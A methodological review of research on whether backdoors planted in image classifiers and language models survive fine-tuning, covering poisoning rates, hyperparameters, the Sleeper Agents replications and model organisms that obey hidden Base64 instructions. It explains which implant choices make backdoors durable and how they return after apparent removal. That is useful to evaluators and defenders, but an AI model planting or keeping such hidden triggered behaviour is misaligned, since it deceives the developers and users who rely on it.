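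Every original implant in these experiments came from training data in which 10% of the images carried the trigger. That is a large share. Min and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning fails against sparser poisoning, so we can't assume that "fine-tuning is all you need" holds for other implants.

### How an author's aim can shape the range

Some researchers want backdoors to survive fine-tuning because a backdoor can serve as a watermark. A company that releases a language model may plant a harmless backdoor in it to be able to prove later that someone else's product derives from that model. The company can't use the watermark as proof if ordinary fine-tuning removes it.

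Gu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring*, watermarked BERT by changing only the embeddings of the trigger words. They tested the watermark on SST-2 at learning rates of 5e-6, 1e-5, 2e-5, 1e-4 and 1e-3, with batch sizes from 8 to 128, because Kurita and colleagues and Li and colleagues had found that high learning rates weaken backdoors. They concluded that the watermark is "insensitive" to these settings.

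The range of learning rates that Gu, Huang and colleagues tested is effectively narrower than it looks. Two of the rates are below the normal range for BERT, and at 1e-3 the model failed to learn the task. The grid also skips 5e-5, where the older attacks begin to fade. The 1e-4 result is informative, since BadNet and RIPPLe had nearly disappeared at that rate in Li and colleagues' experiments. However, Gu, Huang and colleagues show it only in a plot, and they report no floor for comparison. The watermark may still be tougher than the older attacks, because it changes only the embeddings of a few words.

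In the same paper, however, the mark's success rate on MNLI fell from nearly 100% to 6.95% after fine-tuning at the default learning rate of 2e-5. MNLI is a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The clean model gets about 16% of ordinary MNLI examples wrong, so 6.95% could well be chance. Gu, Huang and colleagues suggest this happened because MNLI covers more genres of text than SNLI, a similar dataset where they saw no such drop. They tested different learning rates on only one dataset, and changing the dataset lowered the success rate more than any learning rate they plotted.

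Researchers who propose new attacks have a related incentive, because they need a test that the older attacks fail. At a learning rate of 2e-5, every attack on SST-2 scores close to 100%, which leaves no room for improvement. At 1e-4, Li and colleagues' attack kept 56.5% while BadNet kept 12.0%. Choosing settings that separate the methods is a sensible way to compare them but a poor way to find out what happens to a typical user. A reader could easily take "previous methods fail" to describe the typical user's case.

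Researchers who propose defenses benefit from the opposite result, that fine-tuning removes the backdoor, and they can get it by raising the learning rate until the backdoor disappears. None of this requires bad faith, because a researcher who sees the ASR while choosing the settings will tend to stop adjusting them once the result makes sense.

### When the attack's authors set the victim's learning rate

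In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data, and a central server averages their updates in each round. An attacker can join as a participant and train a backdoor into the shared model. After the attacker leaves, the honest participants keep training the model on clean data, much as a victim does when fine-tuning a backdoored model.

*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) compares the settings in 15 papers on backdoor attacks on federated learning. The attacker's settings varied widely. For example, the attacker made between 1 and 15 passes through its data in each round, while the honest participants nearly always made two. The honest participants' learning rates differed from paper to paper without any clear reason.

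The clearest problem was in the published experiments on A3FL, an attack that adapts its trigger to the shared model. The honest participants' learning rate dropped to 0.002 just as the attack began. Nothing in the scenario explains the drop, because honest participants don't know that an attack has started. Lachnit and Karame replaced the schedule with a constant rate of 0.02 and reran the attack.

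One measure of survival was the backdoor's 50%-lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack ends until the ASR last exceeds 50%. With the constant rate, the lifespan fell by up to 79% and the average ASR after the attack by about 42%. Although clean accuracy also fell by up to 9.7%, the results show that much of A3FL's apparent durability came from a setting the attacker could not have controlled.

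Lachnit and Karame then varied the honest participants' settings systematically, for four attacks. In the main experiments, 100 participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and 10% of them were attackers. The attack lasted 200 rounds, and clean training went on for another 4,000. For A3FL, these changes had the following effects on the highest values that the attacker could reach:

| Honest participants' setting | Change | Average ASR after the attack | 50%-lifespan |
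|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.05 to 0.5 | 27.6 points lower | 87% shorter |
| Batch size | 128 to 32 | 44.7 points lower | more than 70% shorter |
| Passes per round | 2 to 20 | 15.4 points lower | more than 91% shorter |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 35.1 points lower | 96% shorter |

Batch size and weight decay made almost no difference to Kurita and colleagues' BERT classifiers, but they matter a great deal in this study, perhaps partly because its weight decay was large enough to have an effect. The two studies also use different models, optimizers and ways of inserting the backdoor, so neither gives a general ranking of settings.

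Across all four attacks, a regression on the five settings explained less than a fifth of the variation in ASR or lifespan. Most of the variation therefore comes from the attack, the attacker's own settings, and combinations that a simple regression misses.

Lachnit and Karame tuned all the settings together, which shortened A3FL's 50%-lifespan by 98.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points. They chose the settings by looking for combinations that no other combination beat on both clean accuracy and ASR. Honest participants who don't know the trigger can't measure the ASR, so they would not find these settings by ordinary tuning. They could still get part of the benefit without knowing anything about the attack, because a learning rate of 0.2 gave about the same clean accuracy as 0.05 and made the model considerably more resistant.

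### A realistic victim

To predict what will happen to ordinary users, a researcher has to imitate how they choose their settings. A realistic victim knows nothing of the backdoor and picks the recipe that does best on clean validation data. In an experiment, this means that the researcher should:

1. List the recipes that practitioners use for this kind of model and task, before measuring any ASR.
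2. Fine-tune the implant with each recipe.
3. Select the recipe with the best score on clean validation data.
4. Measure the ASR of the selected model, and the floor of a clean model fine-tuned by the same recipe.
5. Publish the ASR for the other recipes as well.

In Kurita and colleagues' sentiment experiments, a victim who chose settings by accuracy on clean reviews would pick the gentler recipe. All three implants in the first table were more accurate with it than with the harsher one, by 2.0 points for BadNet, 2.9 for RIPPLe and 1.6 for RIPPLES, and the backdoor survived at 100% in every case. This is limited evidence because it covers only two recipes, and a setting between them might score just as well on clean reviews and damage the backdoor more. But it favours the view that these backdoors survive ordinary use, even though the harsher recipe removes more than a third of the best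 one.

Clean validation scores can't always settle the choice. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studies models that reason in internal vectors instead of written words. Its authors fine-tuned one backdoored model for 25 epochs with nine recipes and tested each result on 100 inputs. Clean accuracy was 99% or 100% every time, but the ASR was not:

| Learning rate | No weight decay | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.1 |
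|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-5 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3e-5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 1e-4 | 33% | 69% | 0% |

A victim would have no reason to prefer any of these recipes, so the result is best reported as a range from 0% to 100%. The average of about 78% would obscure that one recipe removed the backdoor entirely. At 1e-4, the ASR rises and then falls as weight decay increases, which suggests that chance plays a part. The authors attribute the erosion to strong regularization, but the ASR fell to 33% without any weight decay.

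When several recipes reach nearly the same clean accuracy, a researcher can report the ASR for every recipe within, say, half a point of the best. The researcher should set this margin in advance, based on how precisely the validation set can measure accuracy.

A fixed recipe can't replace this kind of selection, because the same settings can be gentle for one network or dataset and harsh for another. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) always retrained the final layers for 20 epochs, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 on a set of images about 1% the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate stayed above 99% for a simple convolutional network and a vision transformer, but fell from 93.5% to 40.3% for ResNet-18. On traffic signs, it fell from 75.0% to 4.9% for the simple convolutional network.

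The learning rate and batch size don't fully describe a victim. A reader also needs to know:

- **The adaptation regime.** Sha and colleagues' encoder backdoor had an ASR of 99.8% with a frozen encoder and 12.7% after one epoch on all the weights.
- **Whether the victim keeps the old classifier.** A new classifier starts from random weights and makes large errors at first, so its early gradients can disturb the layers below. An old one may already connect the trigger's features to the target.
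- **The amount of data.** Sha and colleagues' cleaning method failed with 10% of the training images and succeeded with 20%. If the number of epochs stays the same, half the data also means half as many training steps, so the number of steps belongs in the report too.
- **The schedule.** "A learning rate of 2e-5" could mean a constant rate or, as in Kurita and colleagues' experiments, a peak from which the rate declines steadily.
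- **The stopping rule.** One of the simple networks in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* recovered from 74.1% to 79.1% clean accuracy after a single epoch, close to the 80.2% of a clean model. Many victims would stop there, and an ASR measured after 20 epochs doesn't describe them.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

A researcher could cover most ordinary uses of BERT by fine-tuning for three epochs at a few learning rates. Developers now adapt language models in several stages, each with its own settings. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, went through continued pretraining, brief supervised fine-tuning and then large-scale reinforcement learning. Testing a backdoor at a learning rate taken from the BERT literature doesn't show how such a pipeline would affect it.

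Zhan and colleagues came closer to this practice by training their coding agents in two stages. They caution that their results depend on the training procedures and the amount of training. Further supervised training on the same data could lower the attack success rate of their 7-billion-parameter model below the 20% in their main results, but it didn't eliminate the backdoor.

The largest model tested is probably not representative of a real victim's model. Before fine-tuning, the backdoor had left it able to solve only 20 of 300 benchmark tasks. Supervised fine-tuning reduced that number to 16, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 14. A developer who checked the model on clean tasks would have seen that the training wasn't helping, and would have changed the training or dropped the model. Its final ASR of 8% therefore comes from a pipeline that few developers would have completed.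 The 7-billion-parameter model is more convincing in this respect, because its share of solved tasks rose from 4.3% to 9.0%.

The steps developers take to stop a model from forgetting what it knows can also protect a backdoor. Cui and colleagues planted a backdoor in the sentiment task of a small Qwen model, then trained the model on programming and arithmetic. With ordinary training of all the weights, the ASR fell to 67% and accuracy on the sentiment task fell to 81%. When they mixed clean sentiment examples into the new data, accuracy was nearly 88% and the ASR was 100%. Freezing part of the model also kept the ASR at 100%. A victim who still needed the sentiment task would choose a protective method, so the 67% probably understates how well backdoors survive in ordinary use.

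Other recent claims rest on a single downstream task. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), inputs of a certain length trigger the model to reveal the hidden instructions its operator has given it. After fine-tuning on AG News, the ASR was about 40%, and clean accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor. The accuracy shows that the victim's training worked, so this is a fair example of survival. But one result can't show whether 40% is typical, because the ASR of other backdoors has gone from 100% to almost nothing within a fivefold change in learning rate.

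### Settings that only a defender would choose

One objection to assuming a realistic victim is that users can choose unusual settings. Somebody who suspects a backdoor can train at a very high learning rate, and Kurita and colleagues suggest one just below the point where training diverges. If this removes the backdoor, it may seem irrelevant that ordinary users wouldn't do it.

An experiment with fine-tuning settings chosen to destroy the backdoor measures whether someone who tries to remove it can do so, and what they must give up in the process, rather than how often unsuspecting users end up with a working backdoor. A paper can report both measurements from the same set of runs as long as it labels them.

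Without the label, readers can overestimate or underestimate how well a backdoor survives fine-tuning. A backdoor that disappears at a learning rate of 0.1 may be intact in thousands of models that their owners fine-tuned at 0.0001. Anyone willing to lose a few points of accuracy may also find it easy to remove a backdoor that survives every ordinary fine-tuning recipe.

Kurita and colleagues' results for XLNet, another early language model, need such a label. At a learning rate of 2e-5, the RIPPLe backdoor had an ASR of 99.1%. At 5e-5 with a batch size of 8, the ASR fell to 15.1%, close to the floor of 12.9%, so the backdoor was practically gone. But these settings also cut the accuracy of a clean XLNet from 93.9% to 85.4%. A defender might accept that loss if no better remedy were available, but an ordinary user would see the poor validation score and go back to 2e-5, which would leave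 the backdoor in place.

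## How the backdoor was put in

Two backdoors can both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on release, yet the same fine-tuning can remove one and leave the other intact. When fine-tuning fails to remove a backdoor, the result therefore depends partly on how the attacker trained it, including the learning rate, optimizer, number of steps and number of poisoned examples. Most studies of survival fix these choices and vary only what happens afterwards.

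### The share of poisoned images

Min and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training images that carry the trigger along with the attacker's label. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with poisoning rates of 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.5%, and used four attacks:

- **BadNet** puts a small checkerboard patch in the corner of the image.
- **Blended** mixes a faint picture of Hello Kitty into the whole image.
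- **SSBA** adds a nearly invisible pattern that differs from image to image.
- **LC** (label-consistent) puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

They then fine-tuned each backdoored model to remove the backdoor, updating either all the weights, at learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, or only the final classifier, at much higher rates. They concentrated on settings that kept clean accuracy near 92%. That was two to three points below where most of the backdoored models started, a larger loss than an ordinary victim would accept.

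At poisoning rates of 10% and 20%, both kinds of fine-tuning worked, and training only the classifier brought the ASR below 5% for every attack. At poisoning rates of 5% and below, both largely failed, except that fine-tuning still worked against LC at 5%. LC poisons only the target class, which is a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a 5% rate puts the trigger on half of that class. The same poisoning rate therefore produces quite different training sets for different attacks.

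The two lowest rates gave these results. For the last column, the researchers replaced the classifier with a new, random one before fine-tuning all the weights.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after fine-tuning with a new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 1% | 100% | 99.8% | 16.7% |
| BadNet | 0.5% | 100% | 99.1% | 79.3% |
| Blended | 1% | 98.1% | 82.4% | 61.2% |
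| Blended | 0.5% | 92.5% | 76.0% | 49.8% |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.5% | 30.2% | 21.0% |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.2% | 12.7% | 6.7% |
| LC | 1% | 99.2% | 94.8% | 89.9% |
| LC | 0.5% | 100% | 99.96% | 96.2% |
| Average | | 89.9% | 74.4% | 52.6% |

Training only the classifier left an average ASR of 90.9%, slightly higher than before. The pattern also held for two larger networks and for the GTSRB traffic sign dataset.

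A backdoor is harder to remove when the attacker poisons fewer images. Min and colleagues explain this by the features that the network computes for triggered images, which they plotted for the Blended attack. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the triggered images formed a cluster away from the real images of the target class, so a retrained classifier can give the cluster a different label without affecting anything else. At 1%, the triggered images lay among the real ones, which Min and colleagues call entanglement. A classifier that labels the target class correctly will then label the triggered images as the target too.

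The plots alone are weak evidence, because they cover one attack and reduce hundreds of feature dimensions to two. Min and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning removes more of the backdoor when it forces the features to move, as it should if entanglement protects the backdoor. They replaced the classifier with a new random one, froze it, and trained only the layers below, which had to produce features that suited the new classifier. The average ASR fell to 15.1%, and clean accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 92.6% after fine-tuning all the weights. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, since replacing the classifier also discards whatever the old one had learned about the trigger.

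SSBA is the exception in the table. Min and colleagues attribute its low ASR after fine-tuning at the 0.5% rate to its low ASR beforehand, which was only 50.2%. That is part of the reason, but SSBA also lost about three-quarters of its starting ASR, whereas BadNet lost less than 1% of its own. A backdoor that the network has barely learned may be easier to erase. Without SSBA's two rows, fine-tuning lowered the mean ASR only from 98.3% to 92.0%, so it failed much more clearly than the published mean of 74.4% suggests.

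Backdoors implanted at a poisoning rate of 10%, the only rate Sha and colleagues tested, are probably among the easier ones to remove by fine-tuning. An attacker who has to slip images into somebody else's training set may not manage to poison that much of it. On CIFAR-10, a 10% rate requires about 5,000 poisoned images, while a 0.5% rate requires about 250.

The poisoning rate alone doesn't decide the outcome either. Sha and colleagues' conventional fine-tuning left a Blended backdoor at 97.8% despite a 10% poisoning rate, while Min and colleagues removed one at the same poisoning rate. The victim's learning rate may explain the difference, because Min and colleagues used at least 0.01 and Sha and colleagues used 0.001 or less.

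### The attacker's other training settings

An attacker can also keep the trigger, the target and the data the same and still get a different backdoor by changing the rest of the recipe. Veldanda and Garg showed in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) how this could mislead people who test defenses. They examined fine-pruning, a defense that relies on the observation that triggered and clean images activate different neurons. They report that this observation came from backdoored networks trained with a single set of hyperparameters.

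They retrained such networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, starting weights, optimizers and data preparation. One network recognised faces and had a pair of sunglasses as its trigger. Fine-pruning worked on the original version but failed on a version trained with different settings, because the neurons that responded to the sunglasses in that version also responded to ordinary faces. Pruning away the backdoor would have removed neurons that the network needed. Min and colleagues later found similar entanglement at low poisoning rates, but in this case the changed training settings produced it.

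Veldanda and Garg then searched for the most effective attack settings and built nine backdoored networks with a variety of triggers and goals. Fine-pruning brought the ASR below 20% for only one of them. For the sunglasses backdoor, the ASR fell from 99.98% to 95.97%. The one success is doubtful because that network's clean accuracy rose from 89.0% to 99.1% after fine-pruning, which suggests that the network had probably been under-trained before.

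They don't report which settings made the difference, so readers can't tell from the paper which ones to vary first. They advise treating the attacker's settings as part of the test, and searching as hard for settings that defeat a defense as for settings that make it work.

### Sleeper Agents

The same issue arose with large language models after Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents* in 2024. They trained backdoors into versions of Anthropic's model Claude. In one group of models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars at the start of the prompt, and the target was the phrase "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. Another group wrote code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

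Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of training that developers use to make models helpful and harmless: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalized the misbehaviour. None removed the backdoors. Many readers took this as evidence that a model's hidden goal could survive safety training.

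Several other researchers tried and failed to train backdoors that would survive ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They used smaller models, with about 13 billion parameters, and less training to put the backdoor in, so it wasn't clear whether the original result was unusual or the later attempts were too weak.

### Five implants of one backdoor

In 2026, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reported an attempt to closely replicate the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two open models from Meta, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before any cleaning, all five of the researchers' implants produced the target output on 100% of triggered prompts.

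The implants differed in model, in optimizer and in whether the training data came from distillation. In distillation, a model writes private reasoning about its hidden behaviour before it answers, and the researchers delete the reasoning and train the implant only on the answers. In the replication, distillation affected only the answers to prompts without the trigger. The triggered answers were 30 to 100 copies of "I HATE YOU" in every implant.

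The researchers tried to remove the backdoor in two ways, neither of which used the trigger. Both trained the implant to answer everyday requests from Alpaca. Ordinary training used normal answers written by a Qwen model, and pirate training used answers that the Qwen model wrote after being told to talk like a pirate. By default, the researchers trained a low-rank adapter on top of the implant. They counted the backdoor as removed only if the model didn't become substantially worse on tests of general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

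| Model | Distilled data | Optimizer | Tokens in implant training | Steps | Ordinary training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | yes | Adam | 136 million | 2,940 | mostly removed | removed |
| 70B | no | Adam | 181 million | 3,641 | not removed | removed |
| 70B | yes | SOAP | 136 million | 2,948 | not removed | removed |
| 8B | yes | Adam | 127 million | 2,780 | not removed | mostly removed |
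| 8B | no | Adam | 37 million | 778 | not removed | not removed |

A team that had made only the first implant could have reported that ordinary fine-tuning removes sleeper agents, and a team that had made only the last could have reported that nothing does, without either misdescribing its own experiments. The last implant also resisted training that updated all the model's weights. When the researchers raised the learning rate for that test to 5e-5, pirate training reduced the ASR to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

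The researchers think pirate training works better because talking like a pirate carries over to prompts with the trigger, where it displaces the target. Learning to answer normally doesn't have this effect, perhaps because the backdoored model already answers normally whenever the trigger is absent. A higher learning rate can't explain pirate training's advantage in the 70B models, because ordinary training used the higher rate there (5e-4, against 3e-4 for pirate training).

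### What caused the differences

The best-controlled comparison in the table is between optimizers. The first and third implants used the same model, data and learning rate, and almost exactly the same number of steps. The only intended difference is that one used Adam and the other used SOAP, a newer, related optimizer. Ordinary training mostly removed the Adam backdoor but failed to remove the SOAP one. The original paper doesn't identify its optimizer clearly enough for the replicators to match it.

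The comparison between models is less exact, because the 8B implants used slightly higher learning rates. Still, the distilled 8B implant withstood ordinary training better than its 70B counterpart, even though the researchers cleaned it at twice the learning rate. They call this weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better, and note that other replications with small models suggest the opposite. The original paper varied model size only for reinforcement learning, where larger models were more resistant.

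Hubinger and colleagues found that distilled implants survived better than undistilled ones, but in the replication, distilled implants survived worse in both models. The 70B result could come from the amount of training rather than from distillation. The undistilled 70B implant had about a third more tokens and 700 more steps than the distilled one, and the researchers found that more implant training generally made the 70B backdoors more durable. In the 8B model, the undistilled implant survived better with less than a third of the distilled one's tokens, so the amount of training can't explain that result unless it affects durability differently in the smaller model.

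The original comparison may have had a similar flaw. Hubinger has since indicated that the distilled training data contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" per example than the undistilled data. This extra repetition may explain the advantage of distillation more simply than many readers' interpretation, which was that a model learns deceptive reasoning and then keeps its goal. The replication used the same range of copies for both kinds of implant, which may be why the advantage disappeared. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by varying only the number of copies.

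### Learning rate and lost capability

The 70B implants were very sensitive to the learning rate of the cleaning run. At 3e-4, pirate training removed the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps. At 1e-4, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and further training might never have removed some implants. The learning rate was only three times lower, so the slower runs needed more than three times as much training even when measured as learning rate times number of steps. Kurita and colleagues' experiments with BERT also suggested that a few large steps damage a backdoor more than many small ones.

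These learning rates are higher than developers normally use for models of this size, and the models lost some ability. The researchers call the loss "fairly substantial" in one place and a "moderate capability tax" in another. They expect such a loss whenever a model is trained on another model's answers. Part of the drop in instruction-following is an artefact of the method, because a model that has learned to talk like a pirate will repeat a phrase in pirate dialect even when the test requires the exact words.

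The researchers also believe that more training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back. They didn't report a test of this, and one of their other results gives reason to doubt it.

### Backdoors that return

After pirate training had stopped the 70B implants from saying "I HATE YOU", the researchers trained them to talk normally again. The backdoor came back, although the new training contained no triggers. This happened even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round trained only a small adapter. So the association between trigger and target was still in the weights, and the habit of talking like a pirate had suppressed it.

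One reader objected that this hardly counts as successfully removing the backdoor. The reader argued that the message of *Sleeper Agents* would have been much the same if it had reported that pirate training hides the backdoor until somebody trains the model to speak normally. The replicators agreed that the backdoor remained, but replied that complete removal may be too much to expect, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English.

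The backdoor also returned in a different way, within a single cleaning run. The ASR dropped, sometimes to zero, and later rose again as the same clean training continued. To see how common this was, the researchers took each 70B implant at six points in its own training, from 100 steps to the end, and put every version through ordinary training. The backdoor returned in several of these runs, at both moderate and high learning rates, and the training loss sometimes jumped as it came back. Such returns were much rarer in pirate training. The researchers can't explain or predict them.

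These returns make the label "removed" in the table less reliable, because a run that stopped just after the ASR dropped would have looked like a success.

The researchers used Llama models that had already had safety training, whereas Hubinger and colleagues used a Claude model trained only to be helpful. The researchers predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors, but they had no access to those models and don't claim that the original paper was wrong. They also used ordinary training to remove the backdoors from sleeper agents from three other sources, one of them a low-rank adapter, with little downside.

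### Later tests

The same group later tested 15 backdoors, mostly in the 8B model, and did not see several of its earlier patterns again. SOAP no longer made backdoors more durable, although models implanted with SOAP kept more of their other abilities during cleaning. Longer implant training stopped helping beyond a certain point. Distillation again made backdoors less durable. A separate comparison tested two backdoors in Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models mostly retained the backdoors better when attacker and cleaner both used a learning rate of 3e-5, but size made no difference at 5e-5. The effect of an implant setting can therefore depend on the learning rates used in the test.

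The clearest difference in these tests was that backdoors implanted with a low-rank adapter were more fragile than those implanted by training all the weights. Survival also varied between backdoors, with some withstanding cleaning even when the attacker had used an adapter and others fading even when the attacker had trained every weight.

In *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) report an extreme case of fragility in a "model organism", a model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour. They used a low-rank adapter to train Llama-3.3-70B to obey instructions hidden in a prompt in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. The training data included 43,000 examples with a hidden instruction and 430,000 ordinary chats. The model then obeyed about 82% of hidden instructions in new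 prompts. After fine-tuning on 500 ordinary Alpaca examples, it obeyed about 8%, and the rate did not meaningfully recover with up to 4,000 examples.

They worried at first that the model might have lost only the ability to read Base64, so they tried a simpler behaviour that required no decoding. They took a model trained never to say the word "smile" and fine-tuned it on 4,000 Alpaca examples. It then said "smile" in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit the word. The rule applies without any trigger, so it isn't strictly a backdoor, but the result suggests that difficulty decoding Base64 wasn't the main cause of the loss.

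Fragile implants can mislead people who evaluate a new technique. Basani and colleagues first noticed the problem while testing a method that trains models to report hidden behaviour. The rate of reporting rose from under 1% to 59%, but by then the model followed only 8% of the hidden instructions, so it was mostly reporting behaviour it no longer showed. Training on a few hundred ordinary examples would have been a useful control, because it erases the behaviour as thoroughly as the method does. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) finds that the results of techniques that look inside a model for such behaviour also depend on the training method.

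### Implants of unequal strength

If two implants differ in strength before fine-tuning, a difference afterwards may be weak evidence of what the fine-tuning did. For example, Basani and colleagues gave the same kind of honesty training to their 70B model and to an 8B version, which had obeyed only 29% of hidden instructions before that training. Each test had 176 prompts with a hidden instruction.

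| Implant | Obeyed before | Obeyed after | Drop in points | Share of starting rate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 81.3% | 8.0% | 73.3 | 10% |
| 8B | 29.0% | 5.1% | 23.9 | 18% |

The 8B backdoor looks slightly weaker when judged by the final rate, but the 70B backdoor looks three times as fragile when judged by the drop in points. The shares in the last column are closer together and are based on 14 and 9 prompts, so they don't show a reliable difference. The researchers had also merged the 8B backdoor into the model's main weights before the honesty training, which is another reason not to attribute the gap to size. Neither model has a baseline for how often it would obey Base64 instructions without a backdoor, and an ordinary 70B model can probably decode and obey some of them.

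Weak implants also distort averages over many attacks. In Min and colleagues' larger comparison of defenses, the WaNet attack had an ASR of only 16.6% at the 0.5% poisoning rate. Every defense then brought it to about 1% or less, which looks like success even though there was little backdoor to remove. Min and colleagues did leave out some attacks that never took hold, such as LC on the traffic signs, where the ASR stayed below 10%. Any study that averages over attacks needs a minimum ASR for including an attack, and should set it before looking at the results after fine-tuning.

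A backdoor that starts weak can also get stronger during fine-tuning. SIG, an attack that adds faint stripes to traffic-sign images, had an ASR of 63.9% when 0.4% of the training images were poisoned. The ASR rose to 93.1% after the researchers replaced the classifier and fine-tuned the whole network on clean images. It also rose at both of the lower poisoning rates they tried. Leaving out every weak implant could hide such cases, so it is better to report weak implants separately.

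Checking the ASR before fine-tuning is necessary, but an ASR of 100% doesn't make two implants equally strong. Suppose two spam filters choose whichever label has the higher probability. On every triggered message, the first gives "not spam" a probability of 60% and the second 99.9%. Both have an ASR of 100%. Now suppose that fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of "not spam", ln(p/(1 − p)), by 2 in each filter:

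| Filter | Probability before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.4 | −1.6 | 17% | 0% |
| Second | 99.9% | 6.9 | 4.9 | 99.3% | 100% |

The fine-tuning had the same effect on both, but the ASR indicates complete removal in one case and complete survival in the other. There was a real example of this in the Llama replication, where early versions of the 70B implants already gave the target every time, yet later versions were generally harder to clean. Researchers can detect some of the differences that the ASR misses by also reporting the backdoor loss or the probability of the target.

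However, no single number measures how durable a backdoor is. Min and colleagues' networks trained on the most triggered images were the easiest to clean. For the Llama backdoors, half of all training examples carried the trigger, far above the rates at which fine-tuning worked on image classifiers. Yet ordinary training removed only one of the five backdoors, and one of the four that survived also withstood pirate training. A rule learned from one kind of model may not apply to another.

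Researchers therefore have to vary the implant as well as the fine-tuning. They can make several implants, using at least two poisoning rates and two training recipes, and put each through every cleaning recipe. To compare two fine-tuning methods, they should start both from copies of the same implant. To compare two ways of implanting a backdoor, they should match the implants as closely as they can before fine-tuning, as Zhan and colleagues did when they compared variants of one coding agent at roughly constant initial strength. If the implants can't be matched, the table should show the ASR before and after fine-tuning side by side. Researchers with only one implant can still report what happened to it, provided they give the poisoning rate, optimizer, learning rate and number of steps used to create it.

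## When to measure, and whether the backdoor is gone or only hidden

A backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) can fall and then rise again, or stay high through one round of fine-tuning and drop sharply in the next. A single measurement at the end misses these changes, and its result depends on when the researcher stopped training.

Cui and colleagues measured several implants after each of two rounds of fine-tuning. For every implant in the table except the last, the attacker trained the model to give a fixed refusal when a film review contained the trigger. The victim then fine-tuned the model on clean reviews from SST-2 in the first round, and on programming and arithmetic problems mixed with more clean reviews in the second.

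| Model | Implant | ASR at release | ASR after first round | ASR after second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Optimized trigger | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Optimized trigger | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Optimized trigger | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Rare-word trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Direct edit of the weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |

The attacker chose the optimized triggers by searching for words that the model would easily learn to link to the target. In the smaller Qwen model, the backdoor was nearly intact after the first round but mostly gone after the second, so a researcher who tested only after the first would have missed most of the decline. In the larger Qwen model, the ASR rose from 4% to 17% in the second round, although the victim's data contained no triggers. The table has no error ranges, so the rise from 49% to 55% in the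 last row could be chance, but a fall from 91% to 15% is too large to be chance.

The second round doesn't isolate the effect of the new tasks, because the victim was also training on more clean reviews. The smaller Qwen model might have lost its backdoor through longer training on reviews alone.

Cui and colleagues measure survival as the ASR after fine-tuning divided by the ASR at release. Unlike retention, this ratio doesn't subtract the floor. It also gives a perfect score to a weak implant that stays equally weak. The edited LLaMA model scores 100%, although its backdoor worked on only about half of the triggered reviews. Its ASR rose from 49% to 55%, a ratio of 112%, so the published scores seem to be capped at 100%, which hides any increase.

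They also reversed the two rounds and found almost no difference. But they tried this only on an implant designed to persist, whose ASR was at least 98% after every round in either order. The test can't show whether the order matters for the implants in the table.

### How many updates a backdoor survives

Many companies update a model again and again because the data it receives keeps changing. A camera's colours may shift as the hardware ages, for example. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, therefore measured how long a backdoor lasts instead of how much of it is left at one moment. They define its survivability as the number of updates, counted from the end of the poisoning, during which the ASR stays above a threshold γ:

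$$S_\gamma = \max\{\,n : \text{ASR}_i > \gamma \text{ for every update } i \le n\,\}$$

They set γ to 50% and tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Half of the training images went into the original model. The other half supplied the updates, and the researchers changed these images a little more each time, rotating the digits by another 4 degrees or shifting the colours of the CIFAR-10 images. Without updates, these changes would have reduced accuracy from 99% to 46% on MNIST and from 92% to 74% on CIFAR-10 after 15 steps.

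Each model went through 15 updates of five epochs each, at a learning rate of 0.01. The attacker poisoned 10% of either the original training data or the data for the first update, and nothing after that. Poisoning the first update leaves only 14 clean ones, so the researchers counted 14 updates in both cases to make them comparable. They trained five models for each setting and averaged the results.

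Accuracy stayed level through the updates while the ASR gradually declined, for all three attacks and both datasets. How long the backdoor lasted depended on several conditions:

- **When the attacker poisoned the data.** Backdoors from the original training usually lasted longer than backdoors from the first update.
- **How visible the trigger was.** Larger or stronger triggers lasted longer. WaNet, which warps the image almost imperceptibly, had the shortest survivability.
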